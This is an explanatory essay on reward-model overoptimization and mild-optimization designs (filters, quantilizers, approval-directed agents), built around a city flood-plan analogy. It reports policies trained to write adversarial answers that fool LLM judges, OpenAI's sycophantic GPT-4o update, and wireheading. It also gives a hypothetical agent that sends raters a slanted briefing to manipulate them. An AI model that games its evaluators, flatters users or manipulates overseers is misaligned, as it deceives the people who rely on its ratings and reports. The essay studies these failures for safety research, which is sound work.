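*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model without new human labels. R2M feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. After each training step, it adjusts the small part of the reward model that combines these activations and produces the score. Compared with ordinary training, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, and by 6.3% on a summarization task.

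R2M takes its training pairs from the reward model's scores, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as the better one and the lowest-scoring as the worse. This may help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy's writing, but it seems much less suited to correcting a mistake the reward model already makes with confidence. If the city's model gave its highest score to a park with an oversized lake, the update would treat that park as the better design. Only a new outside verdict, such as a panel's, would reveal the error.

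### Language models as judges

A language model can also score answers itself by grading them against written criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the accuracy of such judges separately from their usefulness in training. The training method it examines draws a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the rest of the group, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. The paper records how often this happens and how often pairs of answers within a group tie.

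Ties from a yes-or-no judge can protect best-of-n from the most overrated plans, but in training they leave the policy without direction once every draft in a group passes. Even a numerical scale doesn't prevent ties. *RewardBench 2* found that language models asked for a rating from 1 to 10 often gave several of the four answers the same number.

Finer distinctions are only useful if they are reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges' consistency and found about 200% more inconsistency when the candidate answers were close in quality. Ranking and training both tend to produce such comparisons, because the leading candidates among thousands of samples are often similar and training can make a policy's answers more alike. Panels of several models improved performance by up to 15%, while more reasoning helped only slightly. Having a judge first write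 its own grading criteria reduced one measure of inconsistency by 16.1% and another by 11.0%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges as training targets. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a stronger "gold-standard" judge supplied the reference scores. Policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict scored well with the gold-standard judge, and much better than policies trained with non-reasoning judges. The reasoning judges needed to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

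The successful policies had learned to write adversarial answers, which earn high scores by misleading the judge, so their scores don't show that overoptimization was solved. The same answers did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with a language model as judge, and the paper concludes that even strong judges such as GPT-4.1 are vulnerable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing against the proxy eventually lowered the gold model's score. Here the proxy and the reference shared a weakness, so answers that misled the proxy could also get a high score from the reference.

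### Whose judgment counts as true

The gold model in the original experiment also had weaknesses. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 sampled answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 30,000, the proxy picked a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, so the experiment measured it as an improvement over the correct one.

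Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. In the terms used earlier, it measures U − R, the error against a stand-in rating, but not R − V. They also noted that errors might be correlated between reward models. Laidlaw and colleagues met the same problem in their chatbot experiment. They did not train a policy on the larger reward model that served as the true reward, because a policy could exploit that model too with enough optimization.

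Answer keys avoid this difficulty in mathematics, but a flood plan has no answer key. Human raters are an imperfect substitute. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* applied its consistency tests to people and found that their judgments were also unstable on complex tasks.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

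Thumbs ratings are useful as advice. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a person who reads the conversation can find out what. As part of the reward, the same ratings encouraged whatever earned a quick thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

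Penalizing a signal can also degrade it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a warning sign that became much less informative after training accidentally penalized it.

In a closer test of value models, informed panels would judge the winning plans at several strengths of selection, as suggested earlier, and plans from several stages of training. With four strengths, four stages and ten plans from each, the test would need 80 verdicts. That is far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but each verdict would require something like a citizens' assembly. None of the experiments described here used such verdicts.

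## Filters and quantilizers: uses that limit selection

A city that can't afford a panel for every plan can still limit how strongly its value model influences the choice. The simplest way is to use the model only as a filter.

### One filter, different sources

Suppose a filter accepts 99% of good plans and 0.1% of bad ones, and 5% of the plans firms submit are bad. Out of 100,000 submissions, the filter accepts 94,050 of the 95,000 good plans and 5 of the 5,000 bad ones. About one in 19,000 accepted plans is therefore bad.

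Now suppose a firm writes only bad plans and may submit a new one after each rejection. Each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, so the firm succeeds after 1,000 attempts on average, and every plan the city accepts from it is bad. The filter hasn't changed, but the source has. Other sources fall in between:

| Bad plans in the source | Submissions per acceptance | Bad plans among those accepted |
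|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.06 | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 503 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

In every row, the filter divides the odds that a plan is bad by 990, the ratio of its two acceptance rates. Whether this reduction is enough depends on the odds before filtering.

Retries can cause the same problem even when the firms stay the same. Suppose 19 firms write only good plans and a twentieth writes only bad ones. If each firm submits one plan, about 0.005% of accepted plans are bad. If each firm may keep submitting until the city accepts a plan, every firm eventually gets one accepted, so 5% of accepted plans are bad, the same share as with no filter. Limiting each firm to three attempts lowers the share to about 0.016%.

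The limit would also help expose the bad firm. If the model's errors were independent, a good firm would receive three rejections in a row only one time in a million. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that underrates one firm's style could reject everything that firm submits.

The bad firm in this example succeeds by persistence alone. A firm that learned from each rejection could need far fewer attempts.

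### How advice accumulates

A firm that discards a rejected plan and drafts another in the same way is still sampling from its base distribution. However many plans are rejected, the first accepted one has the same distribution as a plan that passes at the first attempt. A firm that revises a rejected plan is no longer sampling from that distribution, because it changes whatever might raise the plan's score. In the earlier lake example, the model adds one point for every hectare of lake. A plan that falls 20 points short of the cut-off will pass once its engineers add a 20-hectare lake, although the lake doesn't change its true vote share. Repeated advice has moved the plan far outside the tested range, even though nobody searched for the highest score.

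Training a drafting model on its accepted outputs builds the selection into the model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes a version of rejection sampling in which developers train a model on its own outputs, keeping only those that a verifier accepts. If the training works perfectly, the new model's outputs have the same distribution as the accepted ones. A second round with the same cut-off then changes nothing, because every output already passes.

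The outcome is very different if the developers raise the cut-off each round, for example to keep only the better-scoring half of the drafts. Each round selects no more strongly than a filter that accepts half of all plans, but after ten rounds the model produces only what was originally the top 1/1,024 of drafts. In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 0.1% of plans are overrated, the overrated share doubles each round, reaching 51% after nine rounds and 100% after ten.

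Ordinary users can supply the selection without intending to train anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and a public dataset collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on such choices. They assume that a user picks one of K outputs, with probabilities proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the user's reward for output x. One round can make an output at most K times as likely, so five rounds with four images each can make it up to 1,024 times as likely. When K is large, the distribution after t rounds approaches

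$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

In the ideal case, t rounds of retraining a model on the outputs people pick as their favorites give the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one training run with a penalty weight of 0.1, although the model never receives a score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated rounds drive the reward toward the highest level the original model could reach and shrink its variation to zero. In their experiments with small photographs, selecting images by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

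Adding original data to each round can stop the accumulation. Let s be the share of the training data that consists of selected outputs, with the rest drawn from the original distribution, and let M be the largest factor by which any output has become more likely. The formula that Ferbach and colleagues use for mixed data implies

$$M_{\text{new}} \le (1 - s) + s\,K\,M_{\text{old}}$$

With K = 4 and s = 20%, M never exceeds 4, however many rounds the developers run. If s is 50% instead, the bound roughly doubles in each round and soon becomes too large to guarantee anything.

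Selection can also use more than one reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider a process that picks one of two rewards at random each time it selects an output. If each reward favors a different group of outputs, the model keeps producing both groups. Their shares stay close to the frequencies with which the process uses the two rewards, as long as neither reward boosts the other's group much. If the rewards are used equally often and each boosts the other's group a tenth as much as its own, each group's long-run share lies between 44% and 56%.

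A city with one model for residents who want parks and another for residents who want storage could keep both kinds of plan this way. But Falahati and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, outputs outside the two high-scoring groups disappear. Using two models preserves variety, but training still favors the plans that each model overrates.

Drawing more samples per round has had drawbacks of this kind in experiments with language models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that a method that sampled 16 answers per mathematics problem did well initially and then overfitted. The paper attributes this to answers that reached the correct result through invented reasoning, passed the check and entered the training data. The model trained this way had a KL divergence from the original model more than twice that of the model trained with the paper's own method, though both were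 small.

Developers also select when they decide which version of a model to keep. If a city trains 20 versions of its drafting model, differing only by chance, and keeps the one whose drafts get the highest average score, this choice can make any particular draft up to 20 times as likely as it would be from a version picked at random. The analysts may regard this as testing rather than training, but the scores still affect which drafts the city will receive.

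### One judge for filtering and reward

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI used the same reward model to filter data and to supply reward when it trained its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI showed a model the company's safety rules, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and filtered them using a reward model with access to the rules. It then trained a model on the filtered data, without the rules in the prompt. The same reward model supplied the reward in the next stage, reinforcement learning.

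The resulting model, o1, was better than earlier models at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. OpenAI measured this with separate public benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. The result shows that using one judge twice can work, but an ordinary refusal benchmark might not reveal answers that exploit a weakness specific to that judge.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model for writing research reports, gives a less favorable example. Its developers sampled reports from a fine-tuned model and kept those that scored above 0.6 both for coverage of a list of criteria and for precision of citations. They designed this filter to mirror the reward in the later reinforcement learning. Training on the filtered reports improved the model, but reinforcement learning gave a better final result when it started from the model that hadn't been trained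 on them, so the developers left this step out of their final run. The comparison doesn't show why, but a model that has already moved toward what the judge rewards may have less left to learn from that judge.

Other pipelines repeat the cycle. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected samples, some chosen by a reward model. An extra round raised the model's average mathematics score from 60.37 to 62.24. In *STAR-S* (2026), a safety model filters the outputs, and the model trained on the remaining ones generates the data for the next round. Each round restarts from the original model's weights, but the training data still reflects the earlier selection.

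### Counting the total selection

If one step makes a plan at most k₁ times as likely and the next makes it at most k₂ times as likely, together they make it at most k₁k₂ times as likely. Taking base-2 logarithms turns this product into a sum measured in bits, where each bit allows the plan's probability to double.

| Step | Largest factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the better half of drafts | 2 | 1 |
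| Train for three rounds on the best of four drafts | 64 | 6 |
| Keep the best of eight model versions | 8 | 3 |
| Adopt the best of 16 drafts | 16 | 4 |
| Whole pipeline | 16,384 | 14 |

The density-ratio bound gives no guarantee for a 0.1% error rate after about ten bits of selection, because 2¹⁰ × 0.1% exceeds 100%. Each of the four steps stays well below that limit, but together they exceed it by a factor of 16. To keep the share of overrated plans below 1%, the city could use only 3.3 bits in total.

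This count assumes that each trained model reproduces the distribution of its training data. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* points out that real training uses a finite sample and may overfit to it. Training can also make the model produce plans unlike any in the sample. For reinforcement learning, the factor isn't known in advance. Lambert notes that researchers closely track the KL divergence during this training, partly because a very large value can reveal a bug.

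Developers can safely use KL divergence for a running total only if they measure it from the original distribution. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and each round of training raises their average by half a standard deviation. The KL divergence between one round and the next is 0.125 nats, so adding up ten rounds gives 1.25 nats. But the average has moved five standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the starting distribution is 12.5 nats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the usual penalty as limiting how far the policy moves from its initialization. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the penalty restarts at zero and doesn't count the movement in earlier rounds.

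### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is designed to limit selection. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, the designer chooses a distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. The quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction, so its behavior falls between a person's and a maximizer's.

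Write a for this fraction, which papers on quantilizers usually call q. An option in the top fraction becomes 1/a times as likely as before, and every other option has a probability of zero. Let C(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm a plan does that U overlooks. Then

$$E_q[C] = \sum_x q(x)\,C(x) \le \frac{1}{a}\sum_x p(x)\,C(x) = \frac{1}{a}\,E_p[C]$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of options has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which options cause it.

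Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule made some option more than 1/a times as likely as it is under p, the whole cost might lie in that option, and the guarantee would fail. Each option x can therefore have a probability of at most p(x)/a. A rule gets the highest expected score under that limit by giving the top-scoring option its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

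A filter can follow the same rule. The city sets the cut-off so that a fraction a of the base distribution passes, draws plans until one passes, and adopts that plan. Each draw produces a given passing plan x with probability p(x) and some passing plan with probability a, so the city adopts x with probability p(x)/a. If several plans tie at the cut-off, the filter has to accept some of them at random to keep the passing fraction at a. The equivalence no longer holds if the city collects many accepted plans and takes the highest-scoring one, because that adds a best-of-n step.

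LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic where new drafts are easy to generate. A 10% quantilizer needs ten drafts on average, the same number as best-of-10, and both rules make any plan at most ten times as likely as it would be without selection. But the quantilizer's pick ranks on average at the 95th percentile by score, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

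The acceptance rate also shows how strongly a filter with a fixed cut-off selects. The filter at the start of this section accepts 94% of plans from ordinary firms, so each accepted plan becomes only about 1.06 times as likely. It accepts 0.1% of plans from the firm that writes only bad ones, so each accepted plan becomes 1,000 times as likely. A city that saw its acceptance rate fall sharply would know, before any panel had judged the results, that its filter was no longer mild.

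The next table applies quantilizers to the earlier best-of-n example, in which the overrated 0.1% of plans have the highest scores and win no votes.

| Top fraction used | Overrated picks | Average vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 10% | 1% | 94% |
| 4.5% | 2.2% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% |

The average model score rises with each row of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns about this pattern, in which adjusting a setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of how a designer could estimate the base distribution's expected error or choose an acceptable risk.

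*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proposes a rule for an agent that sees false rewards in some situations. Suppose observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a share c of situations may be worthless despite a high observed reward. The agent should choose at random among situations with an observed reward of at least 1 − √c. If c is 1%, the cut-off is 0.9. At worst, a tenth of the situations above it are worthless and the rest are worth at least 0.9, so the average true reward is at least 0.81, whereas a maximizer could get nothing. The guarantee weakens when the agent must spend much of its time traveling between rewarding situations.

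### When quantilizing beats the alternatives

Carey compares quantilizing with two simpler strategies, maximizing the score and imitating the base distribution. The true value is the score plus a hidden part that the score misses. Let h be the average hidden loss across the demonstrations that form the base distribution, and let the quantilizer sample from the top-scoring fraction a of that distribution. If the hidden part can only subtract value, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus h/a.

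Suppose scores range evenly from 0 to 100 points. The top fraction a then has an average score of 100 − 50a, so the guarantee is

$$100 - 50a - \frac{h}{a}$$

The best fraction is √(h/50) when h is below 50, and imitation is best when h is 50 or more. If h is 0.1 points, as it is when one plan in 1,000 loses 100 points, the best fraction is 4.5%. If h is 2 points, it is 20%, and the guarantee is 80 points, compared with 48 for imitation. Maximizing has no useful guarantee here, because h/a grows without limit as the fraction a approaches zero.

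The result changes if plans can also have merits that aren't reflected in the score. Suppose these hidden merits can add up to 10 points to a plan. The guarantee of a 10% quantilizer then falls by another 90 points, because merits in the other 90% of demonstrations could offset much larger losses in the top 10% without changing the average. If hidden merits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. If merits are unlimited but no plan can lose more than a known amount, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. A city that knew hidden faults could never lower a plan's value by more than five points should take the highest-scoring plan.

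Carey tested these ideas with recordings of people playing three simple games. In Mountain Car, the player has to drive a car out of a valley, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, the player has to move a one-legged robot forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true objective penalized this.

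In all three games, a reinforcement learning agent earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, and the robot leaned over and fell. Carey built quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring recordings, and they did better than these agents every time.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings clearly beat imitation, but those that used larger fractions performed about the same as imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In theory, Video Pinball should have favored quantilizers, since it was the only game in which the hidden part could never add value. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer. A shortage of data may also have mattered, since the top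 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The city would avoid this problem by filtering fresh drafts instead of training a network on a few old ones.

### Finding a safe base distribution

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, so a quantilizer is no use if most of the options in that distribution are bad. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from.

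One natural source for a quantilizer's base distribution is a generative model trained on human behavior. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task. The model might instead write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. If the prompt asks for extraordinary ability, or the quantilizer selects for it, the output might be what a deceptive AI imitating a human expert would write. The model's distribution includes that plan even though no human would have produced it. A commenter on the post thought that an unsafe training distribution was a greater danger than the statistical drawback of filtering.

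A very accurate predictor creates the opposite problem. If it could predict exactly which plan a particular engineer would submit, it would give that plan a probability close to 1, leaving nothing to choose from. The usual reply is that people's choices depend heavily on which ideas happen to occur to them, so a designer could vary the starting ideas instead of predicting one engineer on one day.

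The city is in a better position than a designer of general-purpose agents because its base distribution consists of plans that firms submitted, and panels can judge a sample of them. If a model drafted the plans instead of the firms, that model would need its own test.

### Rare disasters and rare successes

A disaster that almost never happens under the base distribution can become much more likely under a quantilizer. If one submitted plan in a million includes a dam that would collapse, a 1% quantilizer could choose such a plan once in 10,000 times. A panel that judged 3,000 plans would have a 99.7% chance of missing such plans, so the city would also underestimate the expected cost it was multiplying.

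Another of Jermyn's commenters argued that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. In fact, it requires only that the average cost under the base distribution be finite. But when most of that average comes from enormous, very rare losses, no test of practical size can estimate it, and the guarantee has little practical use.

Jermyn's main objection is that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. If firms would submit a brilliant plan only once in a million times, it is hard for a quantilizer to find that plan without sampling from about the top millionth of plans. The guarantee then allows any equally rare disaster to become a million times as likely. To that extent, a quantilizer offers little that its base model does not. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing when the base distribution is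 safe and the task needs only mild filtering. The reply is a fair defense of using a quantilizer to choose a good flood plan, but it does little to justify using one to make a historic scientific discovery.

The 1/a factor is also a worst case, which occurs only if the harmful plans score highly. If the city knows that errors are concentrated at the top of the ranking, it can exclude the top plans. In the flood example, discarding the top 1% of drafts and choosing at random from the next 4% removes every overrated plan and gives an average vote share of 97%. Without that knowledge, the harmful plans might be in the 4% the city chose, and discarding the top would only lower the average score.

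In the paper, Taylor also proposes requiring a quantilizer to have a low impact only in a restricted domain, to gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. MIRI calls this "targeted-impact" quantilization. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from, since the resulting algorithm looked the same.

### Many decisions in a row

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a city uses a separate 10% quantilizer to choose a plan for each of its ten districts. If the harm from each plan doesn't depend on the other plans, the total expected harm is still at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound can fail when harm depends on the combination of plans.

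Suppose each submitted plan has a 10% chance of draining into a particular canal, which will overflow only if all ten plans use it. If the plans were drawn at random, this would happen one time in ten billion. But if the model happens to give its highest scores to plans that use the canal, each quantilizer will choose one of them and the canal will overflow. Each quantilizer stays within its limit by making its own use of the canal only ten times as likely, but together they make an overflow ten billion times as likely.

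The city could instead draw complete sets of ten plans, rank the sets by total score and pick one at random from the top 10%. Overflow would then happen at most once in a billion times, but quality would improve much less. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the plans in such a set average about 66, compared with 95 when the city quantilizes each district separately. This is because picking a set applies only 3.3 bits of selection in total, whereas ten separate quantilizers apply 33.

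A quantilizer might also delegate its task to an agent that isn't a quantilizer. MIRI argues that it will avoid delegating to a maximizer if delegation is bizarre under its base distribution, but *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. The guarantee still limits the risk. If one in 10,000 actions drawn from the base distribution hands the decision to a maximizer, a 1% quantilizer does so at most once in 100 times. It may come close to that limit because a maximizer's plans would score very highly.

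### A maximizer with few choices

According to one argument collected by LessWrong, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction a of drafts is equivalent to a maximizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/a) bits. In a numbered list of random drafts, the first 5/a have a better than 99% chance of including at least one from that top fraction. Naming that draft takes only log₂(5/a) bits, so a maximizer limited to that many bits will almost always score at least as well as the lowest-scoring draft the quantilizer might pick. For a 0.1% quantilizer, the limit is just over 12 bits.

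The reverse also holds if the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions. The best plan that a maximizer can describe in n bits then has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where the constant c depends on the language of description. A quantilizer that samples from a top fraction of that size will score at least as well. According to this argument, quantilizers therefore fail too, because MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory.

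The equivalence concerns scores, but safety depends on what the bits describe. If ten bits pick out one of 1,024 drafts written the way firms write them, the maximizer is performing best-of-1,024, and no plan becomes more than 1,024 times as likely. If the bits form a computer program, a short one might start an unrestricted search, which could produce something no firm would ever submit. Safety therefore still depends on the choice of base distribution. The argument's unspecified constant matters too, because ten extra bits, though few next to a long description, multiply the permitted risk by about 1,000.

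Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute. Ten bits of selection require about 1,024 drafts per decision, and each further bit doubles that number. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. Commenters suggested training a new model on the filtered drafts, or feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its typical output gradually improves. Either method would reduce the compute spent on later drafts, but three rounds of keeping the top 10% can increase risk by the same factor of 1,000 as one round of keeping the top 0.1%.

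## Approval-directed agents

Filters and quantilizers limit how strongly a score can favor one option over another. An approval-directed agent always takes the highest-scoring option, as a maximizer does, but it scores only its possible next actions. Christiano proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. On Arbital, he describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length. The agent takes the action with the highest expected rating, then does the same at the next step.

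The ratings are hypothetical, so one overseer can supervise many agents without reading most of what they do. A value model can estimate these ratings. The options it evaluates are then single actions, V is the rating the overseer would give an action after long thought, and U is the model's prediction of that rating.

### One action at a time

Suppose an agent manages the city's flood project. It has to brief a panel of residents, who will then rate its next ten actions. It can send a fair briefing or a slanted one that makes every rival design look dangerous.

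| Briefing | Rating of the briefing | Rating of each later action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Slanted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

An agent that plans ahead to collect high ratings maximizes the expected total, so it sends the slanted briefing. Write s for the present situation and a for an action. The approval-directed agent instead chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s, a)$$

An approval-directed agent compares the approval scores of the two briefings, 0.8 for the fair one and 0.1 for the slanted one, and sends the fair one. The later ratings affect its choice only through the overseer's opinion of each briefing, and an overseer who understood how the slanted briefing would raise those ratings would count that against the briefing.

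This design falls between advice and optimization. The agent picks the available action with the highest U, so it can choose one overrated action over all the others, as in best-of-n. But it doesn't search over whole plans or look for ways to make future scores high. Any foresight comes from the overseer, who can rate an action highly for its likely consequences.

The overseer also has to use the rating scale carefully. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it assumes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests a heavy penalty for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small one for needless caution. If staying put when the bridge is safe earns 0.995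 instead of 0, the agent stays. He also suggests giving the top rating to the best action given what the agent knew, which here is finding another route.

### Limited ability and graceful failure

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits how good its decisions can be. In chess, such an agent plays the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. If the agent could predict the overseer's ratings perfectly, it would do what the overseer would have told it to.

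Christiano thought this limit less severe than it sounds, because the imagined overseer can have far more time and help than a real one. With powerful computers and a team of assistants, the overseer might spend days on a decision that the agent makes in a second. The overseer could also rate smaller steps, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine next, and a system that combines billions of well-judged steps could be much more capable than the person who judged them. One generation of agents could then help people oversee the next.

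He also argued that the design "fails gracefully". If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly too, and people will soon notice. An agent with a badly specified goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. If an approval-directed agent turns out to be more capable than expected, it leaves some of its ability unused.

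The argument works best for errors that affect most ratings a little. A careless overseer might also rate a few harmful actions very highly, and the agent will take one of those whenever it is available. Christiano acknowledged that an agent maximizing the overseer's approval might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because the overseer misunderstands them. To address this, he proposed making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well.

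Suppose the agent is deciding how to search for an action with a high predicted rating. If it chooses its methods by their results, looking for phrases that the panel tends to misread is an excellent method. If it instead chooses each step of its thinking by how the overseer would rate that step, it never starts looking for such phrases, because the overseer would disapprove of trying to win a high rating through a misunderstanding.

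An approval-directed agent can't predict a rating before every operation, because the prediction itself takes many small operations and the regress would be infinite. Christiano's solution is for routine operations to follow fixed instructions or simple rules that people chose because they tend to produce approved behavior. Another difficulty is that developers have much less data on which thoughts people approve of than on which thoughts produce results. Christiano thought that perhaps the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior inside it.

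IssaRice's wiki page *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts on this point. According to one, approval-direction differs from maximizing approval because the overseer would disapprove of the maximizing, but nobody has specified the mathematics to replace it. Until someone does, the agent may turn out to be a maximizer with the same problems. The internal version is the more attractive proposal, but the version developers know how to build takes the maximum of a learned score.

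### Moving the evaluator inside the decision

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explains the appeal of the design by comparing it with an earlier solution to a simpler problem. An agent that predicts its future reward and acts to increase it has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. Researchers call this wireheading. An "observation-utility" agent avoids the problem by judging every plan with its present utility function. It gives a low score to a plan to rewrite that function so that it always returns the top score, because the rewrite would achieve nothing the agent currently values.

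Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to human approval, because the agent can raise its score by manipulating people. Approval-directed agents use the same approach again, judging each action with the present evaluator. The current panel would condemn the slanted briefing even though it would win over the later panel.

Demski then raises two problems with the approach. One is how to trust the learned model of human evaluation. The other is how an agent that doesn't plan ahead can compete with agents that do.

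The city can't avoid the first problem by having a human overseer evaluate every decision. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that a person considers several plans per second on an ordinary day, and estimates that useful AI systems might need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned substitute would have to make nearly all of them, and its judgments could differ from the overseer's.

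Demski, discussing a different kind of agent, shows how hard it can be to teach the substitute the right concept. Suppose people label examples of successful and unsuccessful bridge-building, and a model learns what the successes have in common. The rule "people labeled this a success" always fits the labels at least as well as the rule "this is a bridge". More labels can't separate the two, because no example can be both a success and a failure. A model trained on residents' ratings has a similar problem, because "residents gave this a high rating" fits the data at least as well as "residents would approve of this on reflection".

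As a possible remedy, Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases, including worlds where bridges exist but nobody labels them. People could then reject the rule about labels directly. The method requires the AI system to explain its internal concepts in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large unsolved problem of its own.

To illustrate a problem with competitiveness, Byrnes imagines an AI system that is trying to invent a new technology and considers a line of research no human expert has heard of. A learned copy of today's overseer can't judge it, but an agent that plans by results could see whether the research worked. Christiano's answer was to increase the overseer's ability along with the agent's, using iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, AI assistants help a person make better judgments, and developers train a new agent on those judgments.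 Byrnes doubts that such methods would ever produce very powerful systems. How much an approval-directed agent's disadvantage matters depends on the task. An expert panel can understand most good flood plans once someone explains them, so the city would lose little by using such an agent.

### Honest errors in the learned estimate

An agent with no reason to manipulate its overseer can still act on mistaken predictions. In the earlier lake example, the value model learned from small lakes that every extra hectare adds a point to a plan's vote share. Suppose an approval-directed agent designs the park by deciding, at each step, whether to enlarge the lake by one hectare. The model predicts that the panel will approve every enlargement, so the agent continues to 30 hectares, where the lake lowers the plan's vote share by 15 points. A real panel would have rejected the enlargement from 10 to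 11 hectares, which reduces the lake's true value from 5 points to 4.95.

The agent deceived nobody and never looked more than one step ahead, yet it arrived at the same lake as the unrestricted search. The formula uses a prediction of the overseer's judgment, and judging each action separately doesn't make that prediction more accurate. Consulting a real panel every few hectares would have stopped the agent soon after the peak.

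Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with two similar designs under the name "act-based agents". An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take. All three follow the user's short-term preferences about what to do now. Christiano expected the worst errors to be rare. He argued that even a very poor model of people would predict that users don't approve of an action that kills them. Many inaccurate models would also lead an agent to ask the user what to do and to avoid manipulation, and the user could then correct the remaining errors.

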